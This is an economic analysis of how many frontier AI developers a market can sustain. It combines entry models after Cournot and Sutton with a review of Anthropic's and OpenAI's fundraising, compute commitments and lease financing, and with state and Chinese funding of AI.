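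4. Each developer has revenue of *S*/*N* and keeps 1/*N* of that, so it earns *S*/*N*² before fixed costs.
5. Newcomers enter as long as they can cover *F*. Entry stops when *S*/*N*² = *F*, which gives *N* = √(*S*/*F*), rounded down.

With *S* at $1 trillion a year, the results are as follows.

| Fixed cost per developer, per year | Developers the market supports | Revenue of each | Price above the cost of serving |
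|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 | $100 billion | 11 percent |
| $25 billion | 6 | $167 billion | 20 percent |
| $50 billion | 4 | $250 billion | 33 percent |
| $100 billion | 3 | $333 billion | 50 percent |

The number of developers a market can support grows with the square root of its size, because each new developer takes customers from the others and lowers the price they all receive. A market therefore has to become four times as large to support twice as many developers.

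Real developers aren't equal, but the same reasoning works if some can serve customers more cheaply than others. A developer with a share *s* of the market then earns *s*²*S*. In a $1 trillion market it needs a 10 percent share to cover a fixed cost of $10 billion, and a 32 percent share to cover $100 billion. Halving a developer's share cuts its earnings by three quarters, which puts small sellers in a very weak position. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. They would fall far short of covering these fixed costs if they had to rely on those sales.

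### Why the price of one run is the wrong number

*F* includes everything a developer must pay for regardless of how many customers it has, so it covers failed runs, experiments and research staff as well as the training run itself. It excludes the chips used to answer customers' questions, because their cost rises with use and is already included in *c*. A $1 trillion market would have room for ten developers if *F* were only the cost of a $10 billion training run, but the other fixed costs lower that number.

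Denain and Wu found that final training runs take 10 to 23 percent of research compute. If that share holds in 2030, a developer that makes one $10 billion final run a year would spend between $43 billion and $100 billion a year on research compute. The market would then support three or four developers instead of ten, before counting salaries.

Figures from 2026 allow a rough check of the formula. Anthropic is spending on compute at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion. If each devotes half to research, as OpenAI did in 2025, *F* is between $20 billion and $25 billion. Azhar's $345 billion market would support three or four such developers. If frontier models compete for only $150 billion of that, the number falls to two. The actual number of leaders is three, which is consistent with these estimates, but the inputs are so loose that a large miss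 was unlikely.

The model predicts margins less accurately. In it, three equal developers with identical products would each keep a third of their revenue after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic had 41 percent left in the third quarter after paying for all its compute, including research, and 52 percent in the second. Part of that goes to the cloud companies that resell its models. Even so, the figures suggest that Anthropic faces weaker competition than in the model, perhaps because customers don't see the leading AI models as identical or because rivals don't have enough computing capacity to undercut it. Either condition would let the market support more than √(*S*/*F*) developers for as long as it lasted.

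### Why a bigger market may not hold more developers

The formula treats *F* as fixed, like the cost of building the smallest workable factory. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that in many industries firms choose *F*, because they can spend more on advertising or research to make buyers prefer their product. This spending pays off more in a larger market, so market growth raises the cost of competing instead of drawing in new firms.

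Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries across six large economies. Industries that sold plain commodities, such as salt and sugar, could be much less concentrated in larger markets. But in industries that relied on advertising, concentration stayed above a certain level however large the market was.

A simplified version of his model shows why. Let *u* be the quality of a developer's product, scaled so that doubling *u* doubles what buyers will pay for the same amount of use. Suppose the development cost of reaching quality *u* is proportional to *u* to the power β. A 1 percent improvement in quality then raises that cost by β percent.

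1. If one developer offers quality *u* while its *N* − 1 rivals offer *v*, it earns *S*[1 − 1/(1/(*N* − 1) + *u*/*v*)]² before development costs. When *u* = *v*, this is the familiar *S*/*N*².
2. Starting from equal quality, a small proportional improvement raises those earnings at the rate 2*S*(*N* − 1)²/*N*³. It raises costs at the rate β*F*.
3. Every developer keeps improving its product until the two rates are equal, so 2*S*(*N* − 1)²/*N*³ = β*F*.
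4. Newcomers still enter until *F* = *S*/*N*². Putting this into the previous equation gives (*N* − 1)²/*N* = β/2.

The number of firms no longer depends on the size of the market, only on how steeply costs rise with quality. Development spending per firm is still *S*/*N*², so it grows in proportion to the market.

| Spending needed to double a model's value to buyers | β | Developers, whatever the market's size |
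|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 times as much | 3.3 | 3 |
| 100 times as much | 6.6 | 5 |
| 1,000 times as much | 10.0 | 6 |

When improvement is cheap, the winner of a spending race gains a lot for its money, and few rivals can keep up. Developers stop racing earlier when improvement is very expensive, so more of them survive. Disappointing returns to scale would therefore leave more developers in the market, contrary to the usual intuition that they would drive developers out.

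With three developers, each would spend about $11 billion a year in a $100 billion market and $111 billion in a $1 trillion market. If budgets instead stayed at $11 billion, the larger market would support nine developers.

### Does AI behave this way?

The record since 2024 fits Sutton's account better than it fits a constant *F*. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew fiftyfold between the start of 2024 and August 2026. If the cost of competing had stayed the same, that growth would have made room for about seven times as many developers. In Du's data, the equivalent number of equal-sized sellers only a little more than doubled, over a slightly longer period, and the lead changes hands among just three developers. Anthropic's annual compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion, about 90 times as much.

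That pattern alone can't show why spending rose, because scaling laws would make each improvement expensive even for a monopolist. For Sutton's account to hold, developers must also be spending because their rivals are, and there are signs of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to competitors unless its AI can take over improving itself. A company that believes this would find it hard to stop at an adequate model.

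AI research tools may push budgets up further. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If AI doubles what researchers can do but compute stays the same, progress rises by only 46 percent, because there aren't enough chips to test the extra ideas. Doubling compute as well doubles progress. Tadepalli concludes that developers have a strong incentive to buy compute in proportion to their researchers' gains in productivity. Automating research would then make it more expensive to stay at the frontier, at least for companies able to pay.

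Other features of AI fit less well. A soft drink company's advertising builds only its own brand, whereas frontier capabilities tend to spread to other developers in under a year. A short lead earns less, which weakens the case for outspending rivals. Customers must also be willing to pay more for a better model, and at least one model that is nearly as good already costs far less to use.

Specialisation could break the link altogether. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton extended his theory to research spending and found an exception in flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases. Many flowmeter makers survive despite spending heavily on research, because users need different kinds of meter and improving one kind wins few buyers from the others. Gahntz's "Specialized Frontiers" would be the AI equivalent. So far, the leading developers have mostly sold general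 models that compete for the same coding and office work, which is closer to the conditions for a spending race.

If Sutton's argument holds for AI, a disappointing market should mainly lower the cost of frontier training and leave the number of developers roughly the same. Epoch AI's conservative scenario for 2030, which has a $30 billion cluster and one or two developers, would then require another cause, such as investors losing confidence.

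### Price wars and short-lived models

The Cournot model assumes that developers choose quantities, but they also publish prices and can change them overnight. If their models were identical and they had chips to spare, they could end up in the price war described in Gahntz's "Brent Crude AI", which would leave room for fewer developers, possibly only one. OpenAI expects to lower some of its prices in response to competition from Anthropic and open-weight models. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

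For now the effect is modest, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Scarce capacity helps explain why. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which first build capacity and then compete on price can end up with the same prices and output as in the Cournot model, because a firm gains nothing by undercutting a rival whose customers it lacks the capacity to serve. AI developers order their capacity years ahead, so the model fits them reasonably well until supply exceeds demand. Lower prices can also enlarge the market, which the assumption of a fixed *S* rules out. OpenAI's sales grew by almost half in a quarter when it was cutting prices aggressively.

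Developers also have little time to earn revenue from a frontier model. If a $50 billion development programme produces a model that sells well for a year, *F* is $50 billion and a $1 trillion market supports four developers. If the model sells well for only six months and the programme has to start again, *F* is $100 billion and the market supports three. In practice, releasing models twice as often doesn't double the cost, because developers reuse experiments and can build several versions on one pre-trained model. An annual research budget already accounts for this, which is another reason to use it for *F* instead of the cost of a single model.

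Short model lifetimes also make it hard to tell whether Amodei is right that models pay for themselves. A model might cost $10 billion and earn $20 billion the following year, after serving costs. If research spending triples each year, the developer would then be spending $30 billion on the next model, leaving it $10 billion short. A sound business that is expanding would report the same shortfall as one that can never cut research spending enough to make a profit. Sutton's race makes the second case a concern, because a developer that cuts its research budget to show a profit may lose its customers within a year.

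### Slower growth and other people's profits

Slower growth has a limited effect on the number of developers in the √(*S*/*F*) formula. If the market reaches $500 billion instead of $1 trillion and budgets stay at $100 billion, it supports two developers instead of three. Slower growth could do much more damage in the meantime, because developers commit to compute based on sales they haven't made. If OpenAI's revenue grew by 50 percent a year from $36 billion, it would reach $182 billion in 2030, and the five-year total would be about $475 billion, or $365 billion less than planned. OpenAI would save some money by serving fewer customers, but much of the shortfall would add to the $278 billion it already expects to need. Anthropic faces the same risk, with about $895 billion in compute contracts and other commitments.

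All of this assumes that a developer must pay for training from its AI sales. Google and Meta can also use advertising profits, and they may want a frontier model to protect their advertising businesses. Such a company stays in the market if its AI earnings plus the benefit to its other products cover *F*. In a $1 trillion market with budgets of $100 billion, a fourth developer would earn $62.5 billion from AI, so its other products would need to benefit by at least $37.5 billion a year. For a fifth developer, that benefit would need to be at least $60 billion.

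A subsidised fourth developer, backed by a diversified company, may replace an independent one and leave the total at three. When it enters, the other three also drop from $111 billion to $62.5 billion each, and any of them without a rich parent company has to find $37.5 billion a year elsewhere or leave. The total rises above three only if several companies are willing to keep losing money on AI itself.

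They also have less spare profit from their other businesses than before. According to Epoch AI, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, even these companies would have to draw on savings or raise outside money to keep building.

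## Will investors, lenders and cloud companies fund more than a few developers?

Developers already at the frontier could raise plenty of outside money in 2026. Anthropic raised more than $200 billion by selling shares that year, and lenders provided about $50 billion for chips and data centres that it will rent. Newer companies have raised only a few billion dollars each.

The hyperscalers still pay for much of the construction. In January and February, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The total, roughly $500 billion, would pay for fifty clusters at $10 billion each, although most of the capacity goes to cloud customers and the companies' own services. A single cluster in Epoch AI's middle scenario for 2030 would cost $200 billion, about as much as Amazon's entire capital budget for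 2026.

Because this spending has outgrown the cash they earn, these companies also borrow. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and moved a huge Louisiana data centre into a $27 billion joint venture, 80 percent owned by funds that the investment firm Blue Owl runs. Long leases are another way to finance the spending. Amazon has signed $165 billion of leases that have yet to start, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). By the end of September, customers had promised Amazon's cloud business about $578 billion of future spending. Anthropic accounted for 19 percent of that, so Amazon is building partly on the basis of one developer's promise to pay.

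### Selling shares

Anthropic and OpenAI have no parent company to fund them, so they began by selling shares to private investors. The table uses fundraising figures from Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Your AI Reference (2026) and Anthropic (2026). Its last column divides the valuation by run-rate revenue. For November, run-rate revenue is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Share sale | Raised | Valuation | Stake sold | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
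|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% | about $37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% | $27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14% | about $34 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% | about $21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $117.6 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 8% | about $22 |

Anthropic sold a stake of 7 or 8 percent each time, but the last sale raised nine times as much as the first. Investors were paying less per dollar of revenue by then, so its valuation rose because its revenue grew. A developer whose revenue stalls can't count on raising more money for the same stake.

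The November sale was a public listing, which closed on the 20th. New investors paid Anthropic $91.6 billion before fees, and seven suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. Demand was strong. A week earlier Anthropic had proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026), but it sold 1.1 billion at $83, including an extra allotment for the banks. The offering was larger than SpaceX's earlier in the year (Dina, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, 2026). The shares rose 17 percent on their first day, even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

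Before the listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. With the new money, it has about $250 billion. That would cover a $200 billion cluster, but Anthropic needs most of it for bills it has already agreed to pay.

### Borrowing against a lease

Lenders are usually wary of young companies with little record of steady income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got around this when it needed more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which are Google-designed AI chips.

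1. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company set up for the deal, AI XPV Platform, arranged to borrow $34.5 billion and buy the chips in about 16 batches. The lenders include funds run by Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

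The interest rates give some idea of what Broadcom's promise is worth. Lenders receive 5.75 percent on the largest part of the debt, $24 billion that Broadcom supports, and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't support. Anthropic would pay up to $660 million more a year if the $24 billion carried the higher rate. Broadcom's support accounts for only part of that difference, because lenders without it also have to wait until the others have been repaid.

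The buildings have similar financing. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a data centre operator, will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, roughly three quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of the usual cost of buildings, electrical equipment and land.

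Anthropic announced this programme in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way for Anthropic, OpenAI and others by the end of 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, that would cost nearly $700 billion. The lending is already growing. Forkast, a news site, puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, which probably includes a second deal of about $36 billion.

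Epoch AI provides good evidence that the leading developers can raise the money, but much weaker evidence that others can. Lenders accepted only 13 percent of the chip debt without a guarantee, even for a company whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year. A newcomer would first have to persuade Broadcom or Google to risk billions of dollars on it, and both have reason to choose the customer likely to buy the most chips.

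### Suppliers that fund their customers

Suppliers also invest in developers. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March. Seven suppliers bought shares alongside Anthropic's listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Together they provide most of the chips, memory and cloud services that Anthropic uses.

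Three of Anthropic's suppliers have offered it further financing: Broadcom up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the conditions. Broadcom's money is for rent on equipment it leases to Anthropic. Amazon releases $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Google can postpone part of its payments if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so that money might be late when Anthropic needed it most. Google has also now bought shares in the listing, which reduces its offer by up to $10 billion.

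Critics of such deals worry that suppliers are creating their own demand, since developers can use the suppliers' money to buy their chips and cloud services. Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and may provide $15 billion more, while Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Even if Anthropic spent the full $20 billion on that contract, it would cover less than a fifth of the commitment. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and other shareholders.

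### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Newspapers have reported figures from $518 billion to $900 billion for Anthropic's compute commitments. The figures cover different things and come from different drafts of its prospectus, written while the company was still signing contracts.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Spending with six partners over a decade, from a confidential draft |
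| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity arriving in 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | About $450 billion of cloud contracts and more than $160 billion of chip leases through Broadcom, plus up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | A rounded total from the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases signed by 2 November, without the 2028 to 2031 estimate |
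| $900.9 billion | The same, updated on 10 November |

The lowest figure comes from Reuters, in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Forlini gives the range above it, and Mowshowitz gives the rounded $800 billion. In *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*, Michael Parekh (2026) breaks down the Wall Street Journal's $750 billion figure. The deals still under negotiation in that draft are probably the TPU purchases for 2028 to 2031 that Anthropic later signed. Adding them would bring the November total to more than $1 trillion.

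Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. It owes the total of $276.2 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it, though it can also drop any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

The SpaceX contracts are much easier to cancel. They are worth up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expects to reach in December 2026. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Anthropic could therefore end both by the end of June 2027, after paying at most about $22 billion from December onwards. A total that includes the full $120.5 billion overstates its committed spending with SpaceX by around $100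 billion.

Much of the remainder is leases for chips, buildings and power. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, compared with the $482 million it spent on property and equipment in the previous six months, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Tenants can rarely cancel such leases, but the rent usually doesn't start until the landlord delivers the building. Parekh reports that at least 47 large American data centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. If more of them are delayed, Anthropic will pay less than planned and have less computing power.

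EconoTimes reports that only about half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030: $451.6 billion, including $70.7 billion in the first 12 months. Nearly all the rest is spread over 2031 to 2045. After the first 12 months, payments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year, compared with current revenue of about $68 billion a year.

Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June, equal to 1.2 percent of what it has agreed to pay suppliers. Most of its business customers pay by use and can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Amodei said in December 2025 that the company sizes its commitments for a low-growth case, near the worst tenth of the outcomes it considers possible. That is fairly cautious if the company has judged that range correctly, but no developer has been through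 a long fall in demand for AI.

### How many funding groups are there?

A list of the companies that can pay for frontier training today would usually include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Some of these five developers share backers.

| Developer | Where most of its money comes from | Main suppliers and backers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Share sales and customers | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle, SoftBank |
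| Anthropic | Share sales, customers and leases | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, Nvidia, SpaceX |
| Google | Advertising and cloud services | Broadcom, which helps make its chips |
| Meta | Advertising | Bondholders and private lenders |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Rockets, satellite internet, shareholders and rent from Anthropic | Nvidia |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic as one group would reduce the number of separate developers from five to four. Google also owns part of Anthropic, rents it chips and guarantees some of its landlords' income, so adding Google to the group would reduce the number to three. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, and adding it too would leave only that group and Meta. Even those two could be combined, since TSMC makes the most advanced chips for all five developers.

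The count of four is probably the most useful. Google and SpaceX can each train a model without Anthropic, so their links to it don't make their programmes depend on the same money. OpenAI and Anthropic do share some investors, and a loss of confidence at Amazon or Nvidia could hurt both. These investments give the suppliers little formal control. The shares Anthropic sells to strategic partners generally carry no votes, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), while a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

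Control over computing capacity matters more from day to day. At full capacity, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $37 billion a year, almost as much as it was spending on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX owns xAI, a competing developer, and will soon be able to withdraw that capacity on 90 days' notice. It would lose a great deal by doing so, because its AI business produced SpaceX's first profit as a public company. But SpaceX could decide to give up the rent if xAI needed the chips for its own training run.

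Anthropic has already faced a milder version of this problem. It asked its large cloud partners for more capacity than they were willing to provide, Parekh reports, and it believes they increasingly see it as a competitor. It responded with a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases computing capacity from smaller partners that find the land and power and run the data centres. Rent under the programme comes to $125.2 billion over five years before interest. The programme makes Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies that are also its rivals, but few other developers could commit to that much rent.

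### What newer companies can raise

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Mistral each raised about $2 billion in their main share sales of 2025. Several well-known researchers have left large developers to start their own, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who founded Thinking Machines. Reflection, an American company, and Mistral, a French one, develop models whose weights others can download.

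A company worth *V* that raises *R* from new investors has to give them a share of *R*/(*V* + *R*). The last column applies this to a single $10 billion cluster.

| Company | Raised in 2025 | Valuation | Stake it would sell to raise $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $2 billion | $32 billion | 24% |
| Mistral | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | 42% |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion | $12 billion | 45% |
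| Reflection | $2 billion | $8 billion | 56% |

Two billion dollars would cover the $1 billion final run of the hypothetical developer described earlier, but it would pay for less than five months of the research compute behind that run. A newcomer with that much money can therefore afford one large attempt if it already knows what to train, but not a second attempt if the first fails, or the experiments that usually precede such a run.

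These valuations date from 2025, and a successful company can outgrow them quickly. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was only about $1 billion at the start of that year. At a valuation of $100 billion, any of the four could raise $10 billion by selling 9 percent of its shares. To reach that valuation without much revenue, it would need investors to believe it has a research method that the leaders lack. Some may believe that, which is presumably why investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion when it had no product. The four are unlikely to reach $100 billion by copying the leaders with less money.

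A large supplier could also back a newcomer to depend less on its existing customers. Nvidia has an obvious motive, since its customers Google and Amazon design competing chips. Such backing would help the newcomer reach the frontier but might not increase the number of funding groups. Sovereign wealth funds are another possible source of funding. Singapore's GIC was a lead investor in Anthropic's February share sale.

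### If the money dries up

If investors stopped buying shares in AI companies and Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in about $289 billion by the end of 2030, on top of the $250 billion it has. Its compute commitments would use $452 billion and its other costs, at their present rate, about $96 billion, so it would run out of money around the end of 2030. If revenue instead fell by 30 percent and the later payments were spread evenly, the money would last until about the end of 2029.

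These rough figures leave out any computing Anthropic buys beyond its present contracts and the possibility of cancelling the SpaceX agreements. They still suggest that Anthropic could survive several years without new investors. OpenAI is more exposed because its plans already depend on raising more outside money. Google and Meta could cut their spending and rely on advertising revenue. Newer companies with little revenue would be in trouble first, since they need to raise money every year or two.

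Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI bust like the American railway bust could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Investors built more railway lines than the traffic could support, and after the panic of 1893 court-appointed receivers took over about a quarter of the country's track. The trains kept running, but bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many of the bankrupt companies and combined them into larger systems. By 1906, seven groups controlled about two thirds of American track.

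Like the railways, AI developers have large fixed bills and income that can fall. Their suppliers would also be well placed to take them over. Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12 percent of Anthropic, and Google no more than 14.99 percent, but each can waive its own limit. A supplier might offer to forgive rent in return for more shares, or for the use of a developer's models and staff. Microsoft made a similar deal in 2024, without a bust, when it hired most of the staff of Inflection, then a promising newcomer, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Merger rules might prevent an outright purchase, but the developer would still need another source of money.

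The opposing view is that a bust helps new companies by leaving behind cheap equipment. Telephone and internet companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt. Global Crossing listed assets of $22.4 billion when it failed in 2002, and sold a 61.5 percent stake for $250 million the following year. The price of moving data collapsed, and online video companies could build businesses on cables they had not paid for.

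AI chips left over from a crash would help newcomers less than leftover fibre, which stays useful for decades. Chips lose value so fast that a newcomer would have to raise money to buy them soon after the crash, while investors were still frightened. Power connections and buildings last longer, but hyperscalers would be best able to buy them in a bust.

If compute prices fell by half, a newcomer that already had cash would benefit. A six-month run on rented chips would cost roughly $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion, instead of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, and $2 billion would pay for almost ten months of research compute. But the leaders could buy at the same prices. If they cut their budgets, the fixed cost of competing would halve, and a market that supported three developers might support four, as long as customers kept spending as much. If they used the savings to train larger models, as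 Sutton's argument implies they would, the newcomer would be no closer to the frontier.

The effect of a bust on the number of developers therefore depends largely on its cause. If investors lose patience while customers keep buying, cheap capacity could let one or two well-funded companies catch up. If customers stop buying, there will be even more spare capacity, but a newcomer will have little reason to train a frontier model on it. Wheeler's outcome is then more likely, because only companies with other income can wait for demand to return.

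## Could governments fund developers that markets will not?

Governments can pay for things that never earn a profit, so a state could keep a developer at the frontier after investors gave up on it. One reason to do so is the risk of depending on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

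### Training runs compared with other state projects

A $10 billion training run would cost about 1 percent of annual US military spending, but more than a third of what the British government spends on research each year. The military figures in the table are 2024 estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The costs of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and of the Apollo Moon landings come from a 2009 study by Deborah Stine of the US Congressional Research Service, and are adjusted to 2026 dollars.

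| State spending | Amount | $10 billion run | $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government research, one year | $27 billion | 37% | 370% |
| Manhattan Project, total | $34 billion | 29% | 290% |
| German military, one year | $88.5 billion | 11% | 113% |
| Apollo programme, total | $150 billion | 7% | 67% |
| US federal research and development, one year | about $200 billion | 5% | 50% |
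| Chinese military, one year | $314 billion | 3% | 32% |
| US military, one year | $997 billion | 1% | 10% |

A developer also has to pay for the experiments behind each run, so one that did a $10 billion run every year would spend $43 billion to $100 billion a year on research compute. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP in their most expensive year. The same share today would be about $125 billion, enough for one such developer and possibly two. In Britain it would be about $16 billion, which wouldn't pay for one. If runs cost $100 billion, even an Apollo-scale American effort would fall far short.

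### Who pays for Chinese AI

China is the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier. Its companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026 and $193 billion in 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which surveyed 13 of them. American data centre investment in 2026 is around $800 billion.

The Chinese state funds part of the country's AI investment, mostly in hardware. State funds and related institutions supply about 25 percent of direct investment in Chinese AI, according to the same research, as reported in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). In chips and servers, state-backed investors supply 47 percent, and banks, most of them state-owned, supply another 14 percent. The government also set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan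 (about $50 billion). Rhodium Group expects that even a more aggressive state programme would still favour chips over the companies that train models.

Those companies have raised most of their money from the stock market and private investors. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan, or $27 billion, in the first eight months of 2026. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $50 billion over roughly the same period. At that price it could raise $10 billion by selling a 17 percent stake, much better terms than most Western newcomers can get. But investors were paying about 50 times Moonshot's annual revenue, compared with 21 times for Anthropic, so a fall in the market could quickly cut off this funding.

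Revenue is much weaker. Stewart (2026), in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, gives these annualised figures for the six leading companies.

| Developer | Annualised AI revenue, 2026 |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| All six | $11 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $105 billion |

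All six together earn about enough to pay for one $10 billion run, with nothing left for serving customers. The comparison somewhat understates the two largest, ByteDance and Alibaba, because their figures mainly cover selling access to models and leave out other AI business, as 张 points out in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

Releasing model weights makes it harder for these developers to earn more. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026 and sold access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Within 20 days, 26 other companies were offering it there, eight at lower prices, and Z.ai's share of the model's use had dropped from 88 to 22 percent. By one estimate in 张's article, DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

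The large technology companies have other income, but it no longer covers their investment. Combined free cash flow at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Much of their profit comes from online shopping and advertising, which are held back by weak spending by Chinese households.

China has abundant electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of power supply that could help it narrow the gap. Even free electricity would cut the cost of a training run by less than a tenth. Plentiful power helps more by letting companies build without waiting years for a grid connection, and by making it practical to use less efficient chips. The government has also tried to move computing closer to the power. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes "East Data,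 West Computing", a state plan to expand national computing capacity, under which China already had 633 large data centres in 2023. But a frontier run needs tens of thousands of good chips working together, which many separate data centres don't provide.

### Is China shorter of money or chips?

One of the plan's hubs is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has built one of the country's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, then estimated how much power the equipment inside could use. They used Huawei's sales to work out which chips the data centre probably had.

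The Huawei Horinger site in China has an estimated operating capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. The gap will probably stay wide until at least 2028, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for the Chinese site that year.

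Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion so far. Fourteen copies would cost about $90 billion, or roughly two thirds of one year's Chinese AI investment. A determined government could find that money, but getting 1.1 million H100-equivalents of chips would be harder, because Huawei will make only about 880,000 in 2026.

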